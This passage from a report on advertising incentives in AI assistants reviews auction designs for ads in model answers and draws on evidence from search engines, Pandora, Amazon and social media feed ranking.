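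A ban on such recommendations can help or backfire. In this example, if 40% of customers are picky, the company would keep the price at $90 after a ban, and only the bad sales would disappear. If 55% are picky and the company also has a less convenient sales channel that costs each user $10 in effort, it would charge $110 for the recommended product and push flexible customers into that channel, slightly reducing total welfare.

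### Auctions designed to protect the answer

Several models from 2026 apply auction theory to ads in language models. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) proposes admitting an ad only if it raises total welfare.

The rule follows from a comparison over one passage of the answer. If ordinary content fills the passage, it contributes an organic welfare of f. If an ad fills it, some users click, and each click is worth v to the advertiser. Han and Dai assume that the click rate is proportional to the ad's relevance, q, so in suitable units the ad contributes q × v. The ad is therefore worth including only if q × v ≥ f, which means:

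ad value per click ≥ organic welfare ÷ ad relevance

The right-hand side acts as a reserve price, which is higher for less relevant ads. Under the payment rule, advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them, so the platform can use the bid as v.

In their main test, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii. The organic content has a relevance of 0.80, and Han and Dai set organic welfare at 2 × 0.80^0.8, or about 1.67. The minimum bids follow:

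| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Minimum bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Admitted |
| SunWing | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Admitted |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | Rejected |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | Rejected |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | Rejected |

An earlier auction design without this screen put an ad in each of the answer's three sentences, including a skin care ad. The screened version that could repeat an ad averaged 2.15 ads per answer and earned 1.64 per ad, compared with 1.13 under the earlier design, so total revenue was roughly the same. The version that never repeated an ad showed even fewer ads and earned somewhat less in total. Both screened versions produced answers closer to the ad-free one. This suggests that a platform can drop its worst ads without losing much revenue.

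The rule is fragile when the platform has to estimate its inputs. SunWing's bid exceeds its minimum by 11%, so if the platform has overestimated the ad's relevance by more than that, the ad should not appear. If organic welfare is actually 25% higher than the formula implies, none of the five ads qualifies. Han and Dai chose the formula by hand and leave learning it from user data to future work. Errors in estimating relevance also bias which ads pass, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. An overestimate lowers an ad's minimum bid, so the ads that pass will tend to be those whose relevance the platform has overrated.

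Even with better estimates, v would measure only the advertiser's gain from a click, not the user's gain or loss from the purchase. An airline that overcharges for a flight can bid more because it profits more from each sale. The rule counts that extra profit as welfare but doesn't subtract the user's loss. It protects the text of the answer, but any protection it gives users against overpaying is incidental.

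Other designs share this weakness or depend on similar estimates. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answer unchanged and inserts labelled, pre-screened ads between its sentences, which removes the risk that the model rewrites its advice. The paper's definition of welfare includes advertisers and the platform but not users. A language model judges how well each ad fits its surroundings, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.66 with average human ratings. If the errors were normally distributed, choosing ads by that score would capture about two thirds of the gain in fit that a perfect measure would, but the score does not measure the quality of the product.

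Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose a less visible form of advertising, in which advertisers pay to amplify the units inside a model that make it mention their brand. The platform maximises revenue plus a weighted estimate of answer quality, and a language model estimates both the quality and the click rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, also use language models, as stand-ins for advertisers and users. They acknowledge that the stand-ins may be biased, but argue that their search method needs only estimates that remain correlated with true welfare. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation showed that correlation is a weak safeguard under strong optimisation.

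### Advertising or subscription

A company that charges users directly has less reason to steer them. *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, by Hagiu and Jullien, found that platforms that charge access fees have weaker incentives to divert search than platforms that don't. But some people can't or won't pay, and ads may make it profitable to serve them.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, modelled a monopoly that chooses the quality, ad intensity and price of each plan. Suppose users' values for a unit of quality are spread evenly from $0 to $1. Giving one more unit to users who value it at 40 cents brings in 40 cents from each. It also makes the cheap plan more tempting to the 60% of users who value quality more, so the company has to charge them less, which costs it 60 cents. The company therefore loses 20 cents overall, and if it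 relies on subscriptions alone, it offers nothing useful to users who value a unit below 50 cents. If better service also brings in 30 cents of ad income per unit, the loss becomes a gain of 10 cents, before the cost of computing, and the users at 40 cents get a useful assistant.

When a company offers partly ad-funded plans alongside ad-free ones, it lowers the quality of the partly ad-funded plans. Ad-free subscribers then have a worse alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Some users on fully ad-funded plans gain, while those on partly ad-funded and ad-free plans lose. In some settings, consumers as a whole do best under a moderate cap on advertising, because a complete ban also removes the income that pays for quality.

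The benefit to people who would otherwise get nothing is a serious argument for ads, but it depends on the monopoly assumption, and a rival with a free plan would weaken it. The model also assumes that better service makes ads more valuable. Ji and colleagues support this with platforms' descriptions of their own products, not a direct measurement.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, modeled the choice of whether to show an ad on each query. In their model, a company should show an ad only when the immediate income exceeds the future income an ad-free answer would add through return visits and subscriptions. In their simulations, heavy advertising earned more at first but shrank the user base, and switching to ad-free answers later did not recover the loss. The model assumes that exposure to ads drives users away. OpenAI reported no effect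 on trust metrics in its pilot, which suggests that ads below the answer may drive few users away, at least in the short run.

### Reputation when users can't see the steering

Fear of losing users deters a company from steering them toward products that earn it more only if users are likely enough to notice. Suppose that steering a sale earns an extra $10, and that a user who discovers it leaves, costing the company $100 in future income. Steering then loses money only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If the chance is 2%, a user would have to be worth more than $500 to deter it. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends heavily on how often users detect steering, which researchers have measured among chatbot shoppers.

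De Cornière and Taylor compared users who trust the intermediary completely with users who know exactly how biased it is. If users are unaware of the bias, the intermediary chooses as much of it as it can. In the price example above, it sends everyone to its own seller, which doubles its mark-up to $200. Informed users would follow the advice only if it misdirected no more than 30% of them, because beyond that they would do better to buy from the other seller. The average user loses $125 if unaware and $5 if informed. These figures come from an extreme version of the model in which nobody can compare prices independently, but they show how much users' awareness limits the bias. Some bias remains even when users are fully aware of it, because slightly biased advice is still better than none.

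De Cornière and Taylor point out that when an intermediary has a stake in only a few of the markets it serves, its average bias is small, and users may reasonably keep trusting it in all of them. Most questions to a general assistant, unlike those to a price comparison site, have nothing to do with shopping, so good help with homework and email could sustain users' trust in poor advice about flights.

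Competition, like reputation, discourages steering only if users can detect it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, rivals push a company towards ad-free answers because users react to the ads they see and can switch. If users can't detect steering, they have no way to tell that a rival's recommendations are more honest. The company that steers might even attract more users if it spends the extra income on a faster or more capable free model.

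Users' suspicion can restrain a company even when they can't detect biased recommendations, but it can also make them distrust honest advice. Hagiu and Jullien considered users who can't observe how accurate the guidance is but who understand the intermediary's incentives. Whatever accuracy those users expect, the intermediary earns more by delivering a little less, so they come to expect guidance no better than chance. Honest advice would attract more users, but they wouldn't believe a promise to provide it. Conflicts of interest in finance haven't generally led to such a collapse. Mehran and Stulz reviewed the research in *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions* and concluded that important factors mitigate the harm, and that customers can sometimes even benefit. Still, a company that expects its users to become suspicious has a commercial reason to let outsiders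 test its recommendations and publish the results.

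## Evidence from search engines and online shops

Search engines faced the conflict between users and advertisers long before AI assistants did. Google's founders, Brin and Page (1998), described it when they were doctoral students at Stanford. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that presented their prototype, they predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

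One of the top results for "cellular phone" in Brin and Page's prototype search engine was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They doubted that a company selling phone ads could justify that result to its advertisers. They also noted that a search engine could add a small factor to the scores of friendly companies and subtract one from the scores of competitors, which would be very hard to detect. This factor corresponds to the weight w in the mixed objective, and the harm it does is trade-off loss.

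In the last and less obvious example, a major search engine failed to return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary. This could happen without anyone tampering with the ranking, because a company has little reason to fix an error that an advertiser pays to cover. The result would be a proxy loss that ad income helps to preserve.

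These were anecdotes and a forecast. Brin and Page also conceded that some advertisers would always have something new to offer, and the best evidence in favour of search ads depends on this.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Google later measured one downside of advertising, which is that people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Its researchers call this ads blindness. People who see good ads learn to look at them more. Companies usually test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. When the change is more ads, revenue tends to rise at once, but a short test misses both of these learned effects.

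Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. The immediate effect of the extra ads drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system, and even a small drift can hide the learned effect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two designs that isolate the learned effect.

The first adds a "post-period". Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months while another sees the usual number, and then both see the same ads. If the first group now clicks less, the difference must come from what its members learned earlier. The researchers also compared the groups before the test to check that they started out alike.

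The second design measures users' learning every day, whereas the post-period measures it only after the test ends. Google identifies a browser by a cookie, a small file stored on the user's device. Each day the researchers drew a new random set of cookies from a pool that normally saw the usual ads, and showed those users the extra ads for that day only. These users and the long-term group saw the same ads that day, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them. The gap between their click rates showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

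The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate r fitted all ten reasonably well:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−rt))

Suppose, as an invented example, that extra ads raise revenue by 5% at first but eventually make users 8% less willing to click, with half of that change happening in the first 60 days. After two weeks, only 15% of the change has happened, and the company sees a gain of almost 4%. In the long run, revenue falls to 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its original level, a loss of more than 3%.

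Testing every change for three months would have been slow and expensive, so the team built a model that predicts the learned effect from measurements available straight away. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the team's research paper, reports that the two measurements that mattered were the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. The model was based on few observations because each one was a study lasting about three months. Several studies also tested similar changes, so the team warned that ordinary checks could overstate the model's accuracy. The model didn't cover changes to the page's design, which proved much harder to predict.

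Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. The learned effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, and they say it is misguided in the long run to think that more ads mean more money.

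The heavier mobile ad load is an example of trade-off loss, because Google had accepted a worse page in return for income. Much of that loss was also a mistake by Google's own standards, like the sale of product C, whose buyers stop using the assistant. Google removed that part of the loss through better accounting, without a regulator having to step in.

The result has limits. The researchers worked for Google and published no revenue figures. They also measured clicks on ads, which are a proxy for how much the ads benefit users. The method corrects only for harm that users notice. Someone who overpays for a hotel after clicking a relevant ad that leads to a well-made page may never learn to avoid such ads.

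The cut also didn't settle how many ads Google would show later. ADM+S's *A US judge just called Google the ‘highest quality search engine’* (2024) compares screenshots of Google's results for "hotel". In 2013, ads appeared in a coloured box and a separate column. By 2016, the column was gone and the ads at the top looked more like ordinary results. In 2024, sponsored links filled much of the screen, with the main results at the bottom. A few screenshots of one lucrative search are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit poorly with the idea that accounting for long-run effects keeps ads scarce.

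### Twenty-one months of extra ads on Pandora

A larger experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, shows how many people used the service less because of ads, which Google's studies don't show. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of another 10% kept the usual schedule.

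Listeners heard fewer ads than the schedules allowed, partly because Pandora couldn't fill every slot and partly because the experiment covered only its mobile apps. The heaviest schedule still delivered 84% more ads per hour than the lightest. Five of the nine groups show the pattern:

| Breaks per hour × ads per break | Ads heard per hour | Hours listened in the final month (control group = 100) |
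|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 2.74 | 101.8 |
| 4 × 1 | 3.08 | 101.1 |
| 4 × 1.5 (usual schedule) | 3.63 | 99.8 |
| 4 × 2 | 4.25 | 98.2 |
| 6 × 2 | 5.02 | 97.1 |

Each extra ad per hour reduced listening on Pandora by about 2.1%. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or quitting altogether, and little came from shorter listening on the days they tuned in. Grouping the ads into many short breaks or a few long ones made little difference.

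The effect took more than a year to develop. After a month or two, it had reached only an estimated third of its final size. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on trust, but its pilot was only weeks old and couldn't have detected a reaction this slow.

Even the final effect, 2% less listening, is small. One more ad per hour increased the usual load by about 28%, so people would still hear about a quarter more ads. For every 1,000 listeners, the extra ad led roughly three more to stop listening and between one and two more to pay for the version without ads. Goli and colleagues think a uniform increase in ads might lose Pandora too many listeners, but their agreement with the company prevented them from fully comparing costs and revenue.

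The experiment also shows that without random assignment, an outsider could badly misjudge the effect of ads. When the researchers applied standard statistical methods to the control group alone, their estimates of the drop in listening per extra ad ranged from 3.5% to 11.5%. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen all day use up the ads aimed at them, so their heavy listening lowers their ad load, but in the data the low ad load appears to be the cause. Anyone who compares light and heavy users of an AI assistant may make the same mistake.

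Pandora's ads are a clear example of trade-off loss, because the company gave up some of its listeners' enjoyment for income. The ads interrupted the music audibly but didn't affect which song came next. Since nearly two years of these interruptions drove away so few people, the fear of losing users is probably a weak restraint on biased recommendations that users can't detect.

### When search ads help

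People don't always use a service less when it carries more ads. Goli and colleagues mention an experiment by Sahni (2015) in which a slight cut in ads on a restaurant search site did not change how much people used it. In a much larger experiment, more prominent ads increased use.

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied 3.3 million American users of a popular, unnamed search engine. For two months, one group saw the normal results page, while for the other group the search engine moved the weakest ads from the main column to one on the right, which left more room for organic results.

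Users with the normal page saw 20% more ads in the main column. They clicked on 4.2% more ads and 0.78% fewer organic results, and they brought in 4.3% to 14.6% more revenue. They also made 2.47% more searches, though they should have made fewer if the ads had been a nuisance.

Sahni and Zhang argue that the ads supplied information the ranking lacked. Search engines rank a website partly by how many other sites link to it, and a new site has had little time to collect links, however good it is. Its owner knows what it offers and can pay to be seen. The data fit this account. Showing more ads raised traffic to the newest tenth of websites by 10%. The ads also led to a larger increase in use of the search engine where the organic results had attracted few clicks in the past or kept leading to the same site, and in states where more local businesses had websites.

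People sometimes search more because they are failing to find things. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a bug that made the search results much worse in a test on Microsoft's Bing. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to try again and the ads looked better by comparison. A company that optimised either number would have concluded that the bug was an improvement.

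Sahni and Zhang's result looks more like people returning because they had found something useful than like frustration. Users also came back for more separate sessions, which frustrated people have less reason to do. The increase was larger among people who had previously searched for a rival search engine and could presumably leave easily. It appeared at least a day after the increase in ad clicks and persisted after the experiment ended.

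The study is therefore a real case of ad income correcting an error in the ranking, as in one version of the four-product example. It shows neither trade-off loss nor proxy loss.

The result concerns the least valuable ads that the search engine was willing to put in the main column, so it gives little evidence about what would happen if the search engine added many more. The sample excludes frequent users because of an error in assigning them to groups. The study measured people's use of the search engine, so it doesn't show whether they paid more or bought worse products.

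The comparison also takes the organic results as given. For the airline whose home page was missing from a search for its own name, an experiment that removed the airline's ad would have correctly shown that users were worse off without it, but not whether income from such ads was the reason nobody had fixed the ranking. Sahni and Zhang's evidence is a good argument against removing ads from an existing service, but a much weaker argument that ad funding leaves the rest of the service unharmed.

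Ads in online shops may also work less well than ads in web search. Goli and colleagues cite a study by Moshary (2024) of an online shopping platform, where sponsored listings took sales from organic ones and reduced the total number of purchases, but were still profitable. Suppose a platform earns $3 on each purchase, and ads reduce purchases per 1,000 searches from 100 to 98. The platform loses $6 from the missing purchases but earns $20 from ad clicks, so it is $14 better off, even though two people didn't find something they would have bought. If those purchases would have been good ones, losing them counts as trade-off loss.

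### What the court found about Google

In addition to experiments on how users react to ads, lawsuits can show what a company knew and what it decided to do about it. In *United States v. Google*, the Department of Justice and a group of states accused Google of illegally protecting its position in search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on August 5, 2024, that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

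One piece of evidence was a 2020 internal study in which Google examined what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse. The study indicated that Google would not lose search revenue. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power. A company that can lower quality without worrying about losing customers is in much the same position as one that can raise prices at will.

The study concerns what Google could have done, so it shows neither kind of loss. The same judge called Google the highest quality search engine. But the study does suggest that the penalty for harming users can be close to zero. If users have nowhere better to go, or if worse results make them search again and click on more ads, as in the Bing test, the fear of losing users doesn't deter a company from harming them, even when they notice.

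Some people inside Google disagree. Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years, objected to how courts had used such work. He wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when search results are worse, according to Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site. This could be consistent with the 2020 study, since revenue can hold steady if people bring fewer tasks but need more searches for each. A company that tracked the number of tasks would then see damage that does not show up in revenue. AI assistants also had more serious rivals in 2026 than Google had in 2020, so their users may be quicker to leave.

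Mehta was more definite about ad prices, finding that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level", according to extracts in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. Google used what it called pricing knobs, auction adjustments that raised the price of text ads without improving them. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* quotes the finding that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the auction's ordinary "noise".

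The two airlines from the auction example show how a knob of this kind could work. Airline B won and paid $2.50 per click, because that was the price at which its score matched Airline A's. Suppose the platform overstates A's click rate as 2.3% when the true rate is 2%. A's score rises from 0.10 to 0.115. B still wins but pays $2.88 per click, 15% more than before, and has no way of knowing why.

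The user sees the same ad at either price, so the price difference does not directly cause trade-off loss or proxy loss. But users can still lose if airlines pass the cost on in their fares, as sellers do with commissions. They can also lose if the platform goes further and credits A with 2.5%. A would then win with a score of 0.125, although fewer people want to open its ad.

Mehta also found that the ads product had got worse for advertisers. Google gave them less information about which searches had triggered their ads and no longer let them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad on searches related to the words the advertiser chose. With less control, advertisers probably pay for more ads on irrelevant searches. The court was concerned with the harm to advertisers and didn't measure the harm to users.

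In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data but did not make it sell its Chrome browser, according to The New York Times' *The fixes for Google’s search monopoly are a ‘nothing-burger’*. *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that opposed breaking up the company, called the decision a win for Google. The remedy most relevant to this report requires Google to disclose changes to its ad auction, which should make it harder to raise ad prices quietly. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

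### The allegations against Amazon

Amazon resembles a shopping assistant more closely than Google does, because it ranks products, sells ads among them and earns a fee when other sellers make a sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sued Amazon in September 2023 together with a group of states. No court has ruled on whether the agency's allegations, described below, are true.

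According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon filled its search results with paid listings, many of them irrelevant to the shopper's search. Its staff called an irrelevant ad a "defect". The FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told executives to accept more defects because the extra ads earned more than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. The complaint also quotes internal statements that barely relevant sponsored listings were crowding out helpful organic ones and harming consumers.

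Amazon denies breaking the law. When the FTC sued, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the challenged practices had increased competition and given customers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery. He was responding to the whole case, which also covers Amazon's treatment of sellers and their prices, and he mostly did not address the claim about defects. In 2024 the judge, John Chun, allowed the main federal claims to go ahead, and the court later set the trial for February 2027.

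If the FTC is right, Amazon's conduct is the clearest example of trade-off loss in the record. Outsiders usually have to guess whether a company understood the harm it was doing. By the FTC's account, Amazon had a name for the bad ads, measured them, and chose to show more of them because doing so was profitable. Better measurement wouldn't have helped shoppers if, as alleged, Amazon's measurements had already revealed the problem.

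The complaint's evidence calls for caution because its quotations are the most damaging sentences from a very large number of documents, and Amazon may be able to explain them more favorably at trial. An executive who accepted more irrelevant ads may also have been accepting a few bad ones in order to show many useful ones, a trade that Sahni and Zhang's results would sometimes support. Data on the share of defects among the added ads, and on what shoppers bought when the ads were absent, would help to settle this.

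### Product reviews written for commissions

A search engine can recommend poor products even if it takes no money for rankings, because other people profit from manipulating it. Many review sites rely on affiliate marketing, in which a shop pays the site a commission when a reader follows its link and buys something. Even an excellent review earns the site nothing if nobody finds it, so the site has a strong reason to study what makes pages rank highly.

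Early search engines ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the query, so website owners stuffed pages with keywords, sometimes in hidden text. Google responded by counting the links to a page and weighting them by the importance of the pages they came from. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) classes the keyword stuffing as adversarial Goodhart and argues that the observed decline of link-based search stems from the method itself.

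Bevendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, measured how far this had gone in searches for product reviews. For a year they collected the results of 7,392 such queries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They compared these with results from a simple search system run on a large archive of web pages, which gave them a rough idea of what reviews on the web look like in general.

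Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews that the search engines returned did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text, which the researchers took as a sign of lower quality. All three search engines returned pages from large affiliate spam campaigns. Ranking updates meant to remove spam usually improved results only temporarily, though Google's results did get somewhat better over the year.

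This is evidence of proxy loss. The search engines used signals that normally go with a good review, and people who wanted commissions learned to produce those signals without writing a good review. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the researchers analysed the text of the pages and didn't test any products. A plainly written page with affiliate links may still recommend the right vacuum cleaner, and a site that buys and tests vacuum cleaners may use affiliate commissions to pay for them.

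The study can't show that Google tolerated the spam because it was profitable. Google doesn't receive the commission when a reader buys through an affiliate link to Amazon, by far the most common affiliate programme in the results. It might still benefit, since poor organic results can make ads more attractive, and some affiliate pages carry ads that Google sells. But the same pattern would appear if spam were simply hard to filter out. Spam appeared on all three search engines, which supports this explanation, though only weakly, because Bing and DuckDuckGo also make money from advertising and DuckDuckGo takes many of its results from Bing. We would need internal records to tell the two explanations apart, such as evidence that Google had a better filter and decided against using it.

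An AI assistant that looks up reviews through a search engine reads the same pages. It may recommend a product because a reviewer earns a commission on it, even if the assistant's owner sells no ads.

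## Evidence from social media feeds

Unlike a search engine, a social media feed usually has no query to match, so the company has to guess what each user wants from people's past behavior. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) have mostly done this by predicting engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. They have changed their ranking formulas several times, and leaked documents, company statements and outside audits show some of the effects.

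### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it might show, a feed's ranking software predicts how likely the user is to click, like, reply, share and so on. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The full formula often has hundreds more terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with people from seven platforms.

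The weights a feed gives to predicted actions can affect its ranking more than the predictions themselves. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. An insulting political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56. The insulting post ranks above the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

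Platforms funded by ads want people to stay longer and see more ads. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that the general aim of keeping people entertained doesn't help a platform decide which post to show one person at one moment. Platforms can instead measure engagement with every post within seconds. Engagement also seems to measure both parts of the mixed objective, since people who stay longer see more ads and presumably like what they see. A company that optimises engagement therefore never has to choose a weight w for ad income, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of the ranking serves the user and how much serves the advertisers.

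Engagement is a meaningful measure of satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues describe experiments in which platforms gave some users a feed sorted mainly by time. In 2020, such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Facebook's version also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%. However, the normal feeds also used measures of quality, so the results don't show the effect of ranking by engagement alone.

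### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube's recommendation system at first relied heavily on clicks. In its account of the system, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on several promising titles but finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each attempt adds to the click count, even though the fan hasn't found the footage.

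In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking as a better measure than views, which it had used before. Views immediately fell by 20%, a drop YouTube was willing to accept. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that the change increased long-run retention, meaning people's continued use of the service.

Watch time is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because people stay up late watching videos they later regret. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube tests the model on answers held out of its training data. A spokeswoman said YouTube shifted towards satisfaction in 2016, according to Fortune (2019), which also reported that the company was adopting two new metrics, total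 time on the site and "quality watch time".

Even perfect predictions of viewers' satisfaction ratings would not be enough to keep YouTube from recommending false videos. The company acknowledges that someone can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so for news and scientific subjects it has human evaluators judge accuracy and lets their judgments overrule satisfaction.

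### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook began giving emoji reactions, such as "love" and "angry", five times the weight of a like. Posts with many reactions tended to keep users engaged, and engagement was the key to Facebook's business, according to internal documents described in a Washington Post article that Nieman Lab excerpted (2021). According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, one employee warned that the weights could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait.

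Facebook made a larger change in 2018, when it rebuilt its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the feed would favour posts by friends and family over those from businesses and the media. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) reports that one of his reasons was research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being. The stated aim was therefore to use a better proxy for user value.

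Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties responded by making their posts more outraged and sensational, which drew the comments and reactions that the formula rewarded. In a memo quoted by Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021), the researchers concluded that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its news videos and self-care articles now struggled to find an audience, while a list of things white people say drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained the documents, noted that BuzzFeed had a vested interest because it had built its business on posts that spread widely on Facebook.

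In a very large-scale case of adversarial Goodhart, Facebook used comments as a sign of friendly conversation, and publishers learned to get comments by starting arguments.

According to the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company's ranking was not to blame for the world's divisions, and that they had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer the narrower charge that the ranking weights rewarded angry posts.

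Facebook's own experiments found milder effects. In one that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In another, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a holdout group that went without it for six months. But these comparisons could miss much of the harm, because if publishers write angrier posts in response to the new ranking, the holdout group sees them too.

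The weight on anger had a clearer effect. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, internal research found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and that reducing the weight limited their spread. Facebook eventually cut the weight to zero. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the press coverage because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the same fivefold weight did far more to promote posts people loved. This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but the anger weight could still have done harm in the smaller set of posts where anger was common.

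### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they would choose on reflection. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They left out ads.

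Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Because the comparison feed came from accounts that people had chosen to follow, it helped separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of those choices. The differences below are in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological feed:

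| Answers about the algorithm's tweets | Difference from chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

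If the answers followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than 68% of the chronological ones, but people would prefer it to only 52% of them. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological selection, although Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. The algorithm's tweets also made readers slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the algorithm was selecting for strong emotions in general, not only anger.

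The researchers then sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said they wanted and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated wishes therefore removed some of the harm but may have strengthened people's existing opinions. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this.

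The study covers one moment on a platform that has since changed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Choosing ten tweets from 20 is also weak evidence of how a feed behaves when it can choose from millions. But Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in a later audit. They compared the values that 715 American users of X professed in autumn 2024, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. The values expressed by the accounts people followed broadly matched their own, with an average correlation of 0.30, while the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

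Replies may explain part of it. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, perhaps because they often replied to disagree. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, but they would make up about two thirds of the weighted total if each counted 27 times as much as any other action. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 recorded actions from 149 people, and they say their explanation still needs a causal test.

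A feed may also change what people want. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative, whereas earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. If opinions can shift this way, a survey taken after months of exposure partly measures the feed's influence.

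### Less engagement now, more use later

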